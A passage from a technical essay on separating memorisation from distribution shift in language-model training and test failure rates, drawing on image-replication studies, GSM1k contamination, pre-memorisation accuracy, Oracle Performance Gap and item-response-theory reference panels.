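| Best model | 1.6% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| VGG, a widely used network | 7.0% | 15.1% | 15.2% |
| Random features, an older method | 14.4% | 26.9% | 27.0% |

The same shift in difficulty adds only 3 percentage points to the best model's failure rate and more than 12 to the weakest model's. The best model's failure rate still has the largest relative increase, nearly tripling. A model that failed on 1% of the original images would fail on about 3% of the new ones. A model with a low failure rate can therefore fail several times as often on questions that are only moderately harder. Recht and colleagues offer their model as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation.

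Recht and colleagues also tried to find out what had changed in the CIFAR-10 images. They added half of the new images, about 1,000, to the training data, retrained a VGG network and tested it on the other half. If the new images had differed in a way the network could learn, its accuracy should have recovered. It rose from 84.9% to 85.1% in one attempt and 85.4% in another, which is within the margin of error. They take this to mean either that there is no large distribution shift or that the network cannot learn the new distribution. The test is weak because the new images made up only 2% of the enlarged training set.

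When the original training and test images were reshuffled, a retrained VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0%, compared with 93.6% on the original test set, so the original splits were about equally difficult. A classifier trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53% of the time. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for models and did no worse on the new images than on the old ones. Looking through a sample of prompts from each split may therefore miss a difference in difficulty that greatly affects a model's accuracy.

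About 8% of the original test images were near-duplicates of training images, and most models got almost all of these right. Removing the near-duplicates would lower the score of a model with 93% accuracy by only 0.6 points.

### How matching can leave a test set harder

ImageNet offered a more direct measure of difficulty, called selection frequency. Crowd workers saw a grid of photographs and picked the ones that showed a given object, and a photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. Recht and colleagues used selection frequency to build three test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, and checked the images by hand to remove wrong labels. The original ImageNet images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

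| Average selection frequency of new test set | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone moved accuracy by 14 points. Recht and colleagues chose the images in the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73 to match the original test set's selection frequencies, so it is puzzling that models still did almost 12 points worse on them than on the original.

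In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of this drop to the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The Flickr pool also contained many poor images, while the original ImageNet images had already passed a quality check. If a Flickr image had a measured frequency of 0.75, its true frequency was therefore probably lower, whereas an original ImageNet image with the same measurement was more likely to have a higher true frequency.

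They compare it to matching coins. Suppose every coin in one pile always lands heads and every coin in another pile is fair. If someone flips each coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time, they have the same record as the trick coins, but about half of these fair coins will land tails on the next flip.

In a simplified version of the ImageNet case, Engstrom and colleagues work out what matching with $n$ workers per image produces. They give the true frequencies a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the pool and $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$ for the original. The frequencies in the "matched" set are then a mixture of the two:

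$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{original}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 29% of the matched set has the distribution of the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. The original images averaged 85.2% and the supposedly matched ones 80.7%. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the new workers were better paid and more carefully screened, so the team also reanalysed the earlier data. When they chose images using five of the original judgements and checked them against the rest, the five overstated the true frequency by 2 to 3 points.

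Reweighting the new images to match the original images' remeasured selection frequencies reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 judgements leave some noise, and a statistical model that allowed for it reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The remainder could come from other differences between the images, from the reuse of the original test set, or from noise that the model doesn't account for, such as some workers selecting images more readily than others.

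This reply supports the view that the new ImageNet images were harder and explains why. But it weakens the argument about reuse, because the corrected slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, which no longer shows that later models gained more on the new images than on the old.

A developer can overestimate how hard training prompts are by judging them on only a few samples. Suppose most training prompts are easy, and the developer selects those that fail on two of four samples, to match test prompts that also fail on two of four. Many of the selected prompts will have failed through bad luck, so the subset will still be easier than the test prompts. The developer can detect this only by drawing fresh samples.

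### When a model may have seen the test questions

The image models had not trained on the test images, apart from the near-duplicates. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include benchmark questions or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. If a model scores lower on a new test set, the new questions may be harder, or contamination may have raised its score on the old ones.

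Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tried to separate the two. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. They matched the new problems to GSM8K on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and kept them private.

Several checks suggest that GSM8K and GSM1k are about equally difficult. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Given 15 minutes for each set, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the GSM1k problems could be somewhat easier or harder. Zhang and colleagues probably made them easier by discarding every problem on which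 a second person got a different answer, which removed about a third of the first drafts. Many of those must have been faulty, but some were probably just difficult.

Models were up to 8 points less accurate on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both. In the image results, by contrast, every model lost accuracy. A harder test set should affect all models, whereas contamination affects only those that have seen the questions.

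Strong models lose fewer points to a given shift in difficulty. Under the difficulty model described above, a shift that takes one model from 80% to 74% would take another from 95% to about 93%. Small drops among the best models therefore do not rule out a difficulty shift. Stronger evidence against one is that models with similar GSM8K scores had very different drops, and that some, including several Claude models, did better on GSM1k.

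Contamination doesn't fully explain the drops either. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test problems, on the assumption that models assign higher probability to text they were trained on. Models that assigned higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36. A Mistral model trained further on maths had one of the largest drops, though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, had hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers train on data that resembles the benchmark, or choose checkpoints by their benchmark scores. Either would raise the GSM8K score without any training on the test problems themselves.

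They ran these tests between April and July 2024, so the results don't directly measure current models. Templates like those of GSM-Symbolic are an easier way to get unseen problems, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, variants of existing problems cover only a small part of all possible problems. A model that has learned the method for one problem may solve all its variants and still fail on a new problem of the same difficulty.

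## Separating remembered prompts from easy prompts

A model can have a low failure rate on its training prompts because it remembers them or because they are easy. A validation slice can tell these apart, because its prompts are as hard as the training prompts but new to the model. Replacing $F_{\text{new}}$ in the earlier formula with the failure rate measured on the slice gives

$$F_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{train}} = \underbrace{(F_{\text{slice}} - F_{\text{train}})}_{\text{optimism}} + \underbrace{(F_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{slice}})}_{\text{shift}}$$

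### Splitting the gap with a validation slice

Suppose a developer randomly holds back 500 of the 5,000 APPS training problems, fine-tunes a model on the other 4,500, and samples four programs per problem. The numbers of training and test problems are real, but every failure rate in this example is invented.

| Problems | Number | Responses | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on | 4,500 | 18,000 | 540 | 3.0% |
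| Validation slice | 500 | 2,000 | 158 | 7.9% |
| Test split | 5,000 | 20,000 | 3,600 | 18.0% |

The test failure rate is 15.0 points higher than the training failure rate. Optimism accounts for 4.9 of those points (7.9 − 3.0) and the shift for the other 10.1 (18.0 − 7.9), so about two thirds of the gap would remain even if the model had no memory of its training problems.

Because the slice is small, the split between optimism and shift is less certain than their total. If the problems are independent, the standard error on the slice is at most 1.2 points, which it would reach if all four responses to a problem always agreed. In that worst case, the 95% intervals are about 2.5 to 7.3 points for the optimism and 7.5 to 12.7 for the shift. The total is known to within about 1.2 points either way because it doesn't depend on the slice. Any error in the slice raises one component and lowers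 the other by the same amount. If the 500 problems happen to be harder than average, for example, the optimism estimate is too high and the shift estimate too low.

The developer can check whether the slice is harder than the 4,500 other problems by testing the pre-fine-tuning checkpoint on both groups. That checkpoint has trained on neither group, so if it fails more often on the slice, the slice is probably a little harder by chance. A larger slice would also help, but halving the error takes 2,000 problems, or 40% of the training split. Cross-fitting avoids losing that much training data by training several models, each on a different part of the data.

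Part of the 10.1 points may also come from stricter grading rather than difficulty, since the APPS test problems have about 21 test cases each and the training problems have about five. The developer could measure this effect by regrading the test responses on five randomly chosen test cases per problem. If the failure rate dropped from 18.0% to 16%, about 2 points of the apparent shift would come from stricter grading. Stricter grading affects the optimism less, since the slice and the trained problems have the same kind of test cases.

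### Comparing the splits before fine-tuning

Many developers have already trained on every available prompt when they start to wonder about the gap. They can still run both splits through an earlier checkpoint, provided it predates any training on these prompts, including SFT. The reference model used in DPO has usually been through SFT on the same prompts, which makes it unsuitable.

Suppose, again with invented rates, that the checkpoint from before fine-tuning fails on 30% of responses to the APPS training problems and 49% of responses to the test problems. This checkpoint could not have memorised either split during fine-tuning, so the 19-point gap reflects a distribution shift. However, the developer can't simply subtract 19 points from the fine-tuned model's 15-point gap, because that would leave an optimism of −4 points.

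The two models differ in skill, so the same shift costs them different numbers of points. The difficulty model from the image-classification results, in which a shift is a fixed distance on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale, suggests a correction. If $B$ stands for the earlier checkpoint's failure rates, then

$$\hat F_{\text{new}} = \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(F_{\text{test}}) - \big[\Phi^{-1}(B_{\text{test}}) - \Phi^{-1}(B_{\text{train}})\big]\Big)$$

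Here the distance between 30% and 49% is 0.50. Moving the fine-tuned model's 18.0% down by the same distance gives 7.9%, the same rate as on the slice. The agreement is exact because these invented rates fit the difficulty model. In practice, fine-tuning may help much more with one kind of problem than another, which also changes the distance between the splits. A slice is better, but this estimate is a reasonable substitute when there isn't one.

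The earlier checkpoint may also fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as not knowing the expected answer format. If 40% of its responses on each split fail this way, its failure rates become 58% and 69%, and the distance between them shrinks from 0.50 to 0.30. The formula then gives the fine-tuned model a failure rate of 11.1% on new training-type problems, so the optimism is 8.1 points instead of 4.9.

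Failures like these can be common. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' published scores averaged 27 points higher. After Wang and Heckel briefly adapted every model to the task, the average difference almost disappeared, although a version trained on a stronger model's outputs kept its lead.

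They adapted the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They used one question with a known answer to teach the format. For the other questions they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often, so they needed no answer key. To check for memorisation, they adapted models on half of MATH500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the two halves was almost the same, so this kind of adaptation inflates accuracy on the training questions only slightly. A few solved examples in the prompt can teach the format with less compute.

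Wang and Heckel also point out that an official training set may come from a quite different source than the test set. The training data provided with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, consists largely of reading-comprehension questions. An earlier checkpoint would show a gap between these splits, but the gap would reflect the difference between the two tasks as much as a difference in difficulty.

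The comparison with the earlier checkpoint is also limited because training can create a gap that wasn't there before. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes models that learned new facts through fine-tuning. Within a few passes over the data, they could recall the facts almost perfectly, but with full fine-tuning their accuracy on questions that required chaining facts together never rose above 61%. Before training, a model that knows none of the facts would fail on both kinds of question. If the test split requires using the material in a way that the training prompts don't, only the fine-tuned model can reveal the difference.

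### Prompts that leaked into pretraining

The comparison before fine-tuning also assumes that the earlier checkpoint has seen neither split. If its pretraining data included more of the training split than the test split, its failure rate on the training split is too low and the shift looks too large, while more leakage from the test split makes the shift look too small.

In the invented APPS example, suppose leaked solutions reduce the earlier checkpoint's failure rate on the training problems from 30% to 20%, and the fine-tuned model's rates stay the same. The formula now gives an estimated failure rate of 4.2% on new problems of the training type. The estimate of optimism falls from 4.9 points to 1.2, and the estimated effect of the shift rises to 13.8 points.

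A validation slice doesn't solve this problem if the whole training split was in the pretraining data, because the slice was in it too. The difference between the slice and the trained prompts still measures what the model gained by fine-tuning on particular prompts. But any help that earlier exposure gives on both groups is counted in the shift, where it looks like an easier training split.

One way to look for leaks is to give a model the beginning of a prompt and see whether it can recite the rest. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gives nine models the first 40% of the words in well-known riddles. The models that completed more riddles almost word for word also tended to solve more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. That alone is weak evidence that the models solved the riddles by recalling them, since a stronger model might both remember more and reason better.

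The results for individual riddles are more convincing. The study also included altered versions of the riddles for which the familiar answer was wrong. Better reasoning should help with both versions. But in a statistical model that allowed for differences between models and between riddles, an increase of one standard deviation in recall of the original text multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. That would change a 50% chance of a correct answer to 59% on the original and 43% on the altered version.

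A developer could run the completion test on both splits and compare failure rates only on prompts that the model can't recite. This removes the most obvious leaks, but the test can miss prompts that the model can't recite but whose answers it remembers.

Editing the prompts is another way to check whether a model remembered an answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) discusses models that sometimes answered school maths questions correctly without writing any reasoning. They might have worked out the answer internally or remembered it. To distinguish these, the study makes small edits that change a question's meaning. A model relying on memory may still give the old answer. The study also paraphrases questions. A model that can solve the problem should still get it right, while one that depends on the familiar wording may not.

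### Accuracy before memorisation

A developer who saved checkpoints during SFT can also estimate optimism from the accuracy the model reached on each training prompt before it began to copy the given solution. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure and calls it pre-memorisation accuracy.

The method relies on maths problems having one correct final answer but many valid solutions. In one training problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find the total. A model might reach 72 in its own words, or it might reproduce the training solution exactly. Both responses count as correct, but only the first is good evidence that the model could solve a similar problem it hadn't seen.

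Kang and colleagues measure copying by the perplexity of the given solution. For a solution $y$ with $n$ tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes, it is

$$\text{Perp} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\Big)$$

where $f_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole solution. A perplexity of 1 means the model is certain of every token, and 2 means it is about as unsure as if it had two equally likely choices each time. Kang and colleagues choose a threshold $p$ and treat a solution as memorised once its perplexity falls to $p$ or below. Accuracy counts only until then:

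$$\text{MaskedAcc}_m = \text{Acc}_m \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{Perp}_m > p]$$

Here $m$ is the number of passes over the data, $\text{Acc}_m$ is the share of sampled responses with the correct final answer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Pre-memorisation accuracy is the best masked accuracy so far, capped at the current accuracy in case the model has got worse:

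$$\text{PreMemAcc}_m = \min\Big\{\max_{m' \le m} \text{MaskedAcc}_{m'},\ \text{Acc}_m\Big\}$$

*What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reverses an inequality in its definition of a memorised example, which requires a perplexity above $p$ instead of below it. Its formula for masked accuracy is correct and matches the description in the 2025 abstract.

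An invented example with $p = 1.5$ shows how the measure separates two prompts that look identical at the end of training:

| Pass | Prompt A: accuracy | Prompt A: perplexity | Prompt B: accuracy | Prompt B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.6 | 0% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.8 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.1 | 100% | 1.1 |

The model never fails on either prompt after the third pass. Its pre-memorisation accuracy is 75% on prompt A and 10% on prompt B, where it went almost directly from wrong answers to copying. The average pre-memorisation accuracy over the training set estimates accuracy on new prompts from the same source. One minus that average estimates $F_{\text{new}}$, and subtracting $F_{\text{train}}$ from this estimate gives the optimism.

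Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on GSM8K and MATH. For each pair of model and dataset they ran 11 to 14 training runs, with different learning rates, numbers of passes and amounts of data. They then compared the average pre-memorisation accuracy at each checkpoint with test accuracy. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in test accuracy that the measure accounts for:

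| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The abstract of the 2025 version gives $R^2$ as at least 0.9 throughout, so the lowest value may have changed in revision. The points also lay close to the line where the two accuracies are equal. This matters more here, because a measure can have a high $R^2$ and still be consistently too high or too low. Ordinary training accuracy was a poor guide to test accuracy, since several Llama models had almost perfect accuracy on their GSM8K training problems but very different test scores.

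For Llama on GSM8K, the estimated difference between training and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual difference. Three earlier measures, including how far the model's weights had moved during training, had correlations no stronger than 0.72, positive or negative.

These results depend on Kang and colleagues' assumption that the training and test problems come from the same distribution. Under that assumption there is no shift, and the whole gap is optimism. If the test split is harder, pre-memorisation accuracy still estimates accuracy on new prompts like the training prompts. In the APPS example, it should give a failure rate near 7.9%, which is still 10.1 points below the test rate.

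This concern matters in practice because of how the threshold $p$ is chosen. Kang and colleagues try many values and keep the one that best predicts test accuracy. They found that one to three training runs were enough to set $p$, and that a value set on half of the test questions also worked on the other half. However, a developer who sets $p$ on a harder test split would tend to pick a value that makes the measure match the 18.0% test failure rate, and would mistake the shift for optimism. Setting $p$ properly requires new prompts from the training source, so the method still needs a slice. Its main advantage is that, after an initial calibration, developers can use it on later SFT runs with the same model and dataset.

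Pre-memorisation accuracy also indicates which trained prompts a model is likely to have memorised without learning how to solve them. Kang and colleagues had models continue from openings such as "First" or "We know that", which differed from the start of the given solution. The models had been almost perfect on the unaltered training prompts, but their accuracy fell sharply with the new openings, especially on prompts with low pre-memorisation accuracy. Counting failures on the original prompts would have missed these weaknesses.

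Kang and colleagues had a GPT model rephrase prompts with a pre-memorisation accuracy below 75% and added the new versions to the training set. To reach a given test accuracy, they then needed about half as much data on GSM8K, and two thirds as much on the easier levels of MATH, as when they added new examples without regard to difficulty.

### Training on the test questions

Optimism comes from exposure to particular prompts, so it can also be measured by changing which model has seen them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, train one copy of a model on the training split and another on the test split, and give both copies the test questions. They call the difference the Oracle Performance Gap, and express it as a share of the second copy's accuracy:

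$$\text{OPG} = \frac{\text{Acc}(\text{trained on test}) - \text{Acc}(\text{trained on train})}{\text{Acc}(\text{trained on test})}$$

Both accuracies are for the same questions, so a difference in difficulty between the splits can't produce the gap directly. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the accuracies on the test questions were:

| Benchmark | SFT on training split | SFT on test split | RL on training split | RL on test split |
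|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 42.0% | 64.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K | 75.4% | 79.0% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler | 23.5% | 36.8% | 42.4% | 42.6% |

DeepScaler is a collection of about 40,000 maths problems, mostly from competitions. RL here means reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question (five in this case) and favours those that score above the group's average.

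On MATH, exposure to the test questions made a 22-point difference after SFT and none after reinforcement learning. One explanation is that SFT gives the model a solution to copy, while GRPO only rewards the model's own correct answers. The amount of training data also mattered little in reinforcement learning. A model trained on a tenth of the MATH training split scored 73.6%, up from 68.8% before training, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than learning individual problems.

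The SFT results need more caution. The model that scored 42.0% was trained on step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, while a second model, trained only on questions and final answers, scored 23.6%. Chen and colleagues don't clearly state which format they used for the model trained on the test split. If it had only final answers, the right comparison is with 23.6%, and the gap is 41 points. SFT also lowered the MATH score in every case, and even the model trained on the test questions scored below the untrained model's 68.8%. The 22-point gap is therefore the effect of exposure in an SFT run that made the model worse overall, and a better run could have a very different gap.

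There is more evidence for the near-zero gaps in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with another algorithm, with Llama 3 8B, and on questions about medicine, logic and Wikipedia articles. The gap was slightly positive in all these tests but never more than 1.6%, so exposure probably helps a little. The confidence intervals in the main results reflect variation across ten evaluations of each trained model, but not the variation from training the models again.

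The gap could also be small if Qwen2.5 saw the test questions in pretraining, because both copies would then have been exposed to them. Chen and colleagues argue against such a leak by noting that fine-tuning clearly improved the model, but a model may still get better at answering questions it has already seen.

They interpret the missing gap as a flaw in the benchmarks, which they think no longer distinguish models that generalise from models that don't. The same result is good news for a developer who mines failures, because if training on a question gives a model no advantage on it, the failure rate on trained prompts is close to the rate on new prompts of the same kind. It may still be far from the test failure rate. In the invented APPS example, suppose a copy trained on the test problems fails on 13% of responses to them. That is 5 points below the first copy's 18.0%, while the gap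 between the first copy's training and test failure rates is 15 points.

The Oracle Performance Gap can also differ from the optimism when the splits come from different sources. The copy trained on the test split learns the exact questions, but it also learns how to answer that kind of question. Some of its advantage would carry over to new test questions, so that part isn't memory of particular prompts. Chen and colleagues find larger gaps when they train and test on separate difficulty levels, which fits this explanation.

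### Optimism over repeated rounds

Failures mined over several rounds all come from the same prompts, and the failure rate on those prompts can become more optimistic with each round. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues observed this in *Beyond Human Data* (2023) with ReST-EM, a method that trains a model on its own correct solutions. In each round, they sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems or 64 to each of 2,342 introductory APPS problems. They kept up to ten correct solutions per problem, fine-tuned the original model on them, and used the fine-tuned model to generate solutions for the next round.

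Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily each round. On MATH, test accuracy improved only slightly after the first round. The largest model scored 41% in the second round and 41.9% in the third. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round while training accuracy kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of APPS problems, which is about a third the size of the MATH set.

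The difference in difficulty tiers between the APPS splits can't explain this, because both the training and test problems were introductory. Any other fixed difference in difficulty would have been there from the beginning, so it could explain a gap in the first round but not why the two accuracies then moved in opposite directions. The growing part of the gap is therefore mostly optimism. Singh and colleagues restarted from the original model every time, so restarting doesn't prevent optimism if the training problems stay the same.

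A developer who mines negatives over several rounds could mistake fewer failures on the training prompts for progress, even as the model fails more often on new ones. Measuring the failure rate on the slice after every round would show whether this is happening.

Long reinforcement learning runs can have the same problem, despite Chen and colleagues' results. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports on a model trained to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks that code meets its specification. Training made about 13 passes over the prompts, compared with Chen and colleagues' five. The average reward was lower on held-out prompts than on training prompts. The held-out reward peaked at 0.581 at step 430, and the gap widened late in the run as the training reward kept improving. The training figure averages eight responses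 per prompt and the held-out figure uses one, but that doesn't explain the gap.

High optimism doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become worse. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and Blankevoort (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 128 times on each of 400 worked solutions. It scored 12 to 26 points higher on difficult maths and science questions than the same model trained once on each of 51,200 solutions, which takes the same number of updates. The gains from repetition levelled off only when the model could predict its training solutions perfectly. Such a model would probably fail on very few of its 400 training prompts, so the developer would learn almost nothing from those prompts about its failures on others.

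Xie and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, found a similar combination in logic puzzles. Fine-tuned models solved nearly 100% of their training puzzles but failed when the researchers changed those puzzles slightly. The models also improved on puzzles they had never seen. According to *How to Measure Memorization in Reasoning Tasks*, the project's website, Llama 3 8B kept getting more accurate on unseen puzzles with further training passes, even as it memorised more of the training set. A developer with a model like this has good reason to continue training, but needs altered or new puzzles to find the errors that remain.

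## Testing whether one split is harder

A validation slice measures how many points of a gap come from the shift, but not what kind of shift it is. In the APPS example, with its invented failure rates, the shift accounted for 10.1 points. That could be because the test problems are harder for any model, or because fine-tuning on mostly introductory problems prepared this model badly for the others. A developer can assess difficulty more directly using human ratings, the failures of other models, or the text of the prompts.

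### Human ratings and answer length

Many benchmarks label questions by difficulty tier or school grade level, and anyone can count the words in a question or the steps in its solution. These measures help only if models fail more often on questions that people rate as hard or that have more words or steps.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, checked this on six benchmarks. They collected existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran standard tests on thousands of models. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each benchmark. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, they estimated how difficult each question was for models, and then compared that ranking with human measures. Some of the rank correlations were:

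| Benchmark | Human measure | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Solution steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Solution steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR, a multi-step reasoning test | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | Answer length | −0.28 |

The first two correlations are the highest the study found. On ARC, a set of school science questions, experts' difficulty ratings and school grades correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. Longer reference answers suggest harder questions on MATH but easier ones on MMLU-Pro, so a developer who finds longer answers in the test split can't tell from that alone whether the split is harder.

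The MATH figures probably understate how useful human labels can be. Kordi and colleagues had 1,324 MATH questions, exactly the number of test problems at the hardest of the five levels, so the leaderboard seems to have used only that level. Correlations within one level can't show whether higher levels are harder for models.

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, found another sign that a problem's appearance is a poor guide. A language model labelled competition maths problems for topic, number of steps, amount of computation and need for a key insight, among other things. Together, these labels explained only 2% of the predictable variation in which rarely solved problems a small model learned to solve. Duan measured improvement rather than difficulty, but a developer choosing negatives cares about both.

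Difficulty estimated from models' answers seems to carry over to other models. When Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models, which were not used in the estimates, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest. However, leaderboard results normally cover test questions. The training prompts have no such scores, so the developer has to run models on them.

### A panel of reference models

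A reference panel consists of several models that have trained on neither split. The developer runs each model on samples of both splits, with the same settings and grader, and compares its two failure rates. Memory of the prompts can't explain a gap between those rates, because the model didn't train on either split.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same logic to check whether a model of tabular data was trained on a particular dataset. The suspect dataset may differ from the comparison data regardless of training, so the paper repeats the check with a "blind" model trained on entirely different data. Any difference in the blind model's results must come from the datasets themselves, so only the amount by which the first model's difference exceeds it counts as evidence of training.

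Item response theory (IRT), which estimates question difficulty and model ability together, puts panel models of different skill on a common scale. In its one-parameter form, which Kordi and colleagues used, the probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the prompt's difficulty. (The formula in their paper has $\beta_j$, a misprint.) If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of failure, then

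$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_i - \theta_j$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of failure. When one model answers two prompts, subtracting one prompt's log-odds from the other's cancels the model's ability and leaves only the difference in difficulty. This difference should therefore be the same for every model.

This works only if the same models answer both splits. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero. If a developer estimates difficulty separately for each split, the average could be zero for both even though one split is much harder. Fitting both splits together, with one ability per model, puts their difficulties on the same scale. Kordi and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, so their scores can't be compared between benchmarks. They used *py-irt*, a Python package that can also fit a joint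 model.

An increase of one unit in log-odds multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.7, which can mean very different numbers of points:

| Failure rate on the easier prompt | Failure rate one unit harder | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points |
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 points |
| 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

A shift that raises one model's failure rate by 20 points may raise a stronger model's by less than 2, so models with moderate failure rates are the best ones to test with. Suppose the test split is half a unit harder and the developer samples each prompt once. With a model that fails on 30% of training prompts, about 270 prompts from each split give an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5% level, while with a model that fails on 3%, about 1,700 from each are needed.

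Testing more models doesn't replace testing more prompts, because an unlucky sample of prompts affects every model. The error bars should be calculated by prompt, as they should be for repeated responses from one model.

The formula applies to single prompts, but a split's failure rate is an average over many. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on half the prompts and 50% on the rest, for an average of 25.5%. If every prompt became one log-odds unit harder, the average would rise to 37.9%, an increase of only 0.58 units. Comparing the log-odds of two averages can therefore understate the shift in individual prompts. The formula also ignores guessing, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

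The choice of curve also matters, especially at low failure rates. In the invented APPS example, the checkpoint from before fine-tuning failed on 30% of training problems and 49% of test problems, a difference of 0.81 in log-odds. Subtracting that difference from the log-odds of the fine-tuned model's 18.0% test failure rate gives a failure rate of 8.9% on new training-type problems, one percentage point higher than the earlier calculation with the normal curve.

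#### Reading a panel's results

The GSM1k study shows how to read results from many models. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 60 models on both GSM8K and the new problems written to match it. Converting the results for five of them to log-odds gives:

| Model | Failure rate, GSM8K | Failure rate, GSM1k | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.9% | 7.1% | +0.03 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19.8% | 17.6% | −0.14 |
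| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20.3% | 16.5% | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.8% | 31.0% | +0.31 |
| Yi 6B Chat | 56.3% | 64.3% | +0.34 |

The 95% margins on these changes range from about 0.16 to 0.31. Gemini and Llama had similar failure rates on GSM8K, but their rates changed in opposite directions, which a single difference in difficulty can't explain.

Any of these models might have seen GSM8K in training, so their scores don't cleanly show whether GSM1k is harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, and found little difference between the two sets. But models old enough to be free of contamination may be too weak to reveal a shift in difficulty. The largest GPT-2 model solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, or about 12 problems and 8. In log-odds, GSM1k is 0.25 units harder, with a margin of about 0.9 either way. The result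 is therefore compatible with a full unit of extra difficulty, which would raise another model's failure rate from 25% to 48%.

Formatting failures can also distort the comparison between splits. With the standard prompt, a DeepSeek maths model solved 18.7% of GSM8K and 21.7% of GSM1k, so the new problems in GSM1k looked easier. With another prompt, it solved 76.0% of GSM8K and 69.6% of GSM1k, so the new problems looked harder. The first prompt was evidently a poor test of the model's maths. Before comparing splits, a developer should read a few of each panel model's failures to check that they are real mistakes.

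#### Which models belong on the panel

IRT with one difficulty per prompt assumes that the same prompts are hard for all models. Duan's results suggest caution about this assumption. The study compared 18 versions of two small base models that various groups had trained further, mostly with reinforcement learning. Versions of the same base model largely improved on the same problems. The correlation between the two base models was only 0.25 on the 152 problems that both solved sometimes but at most half the time.

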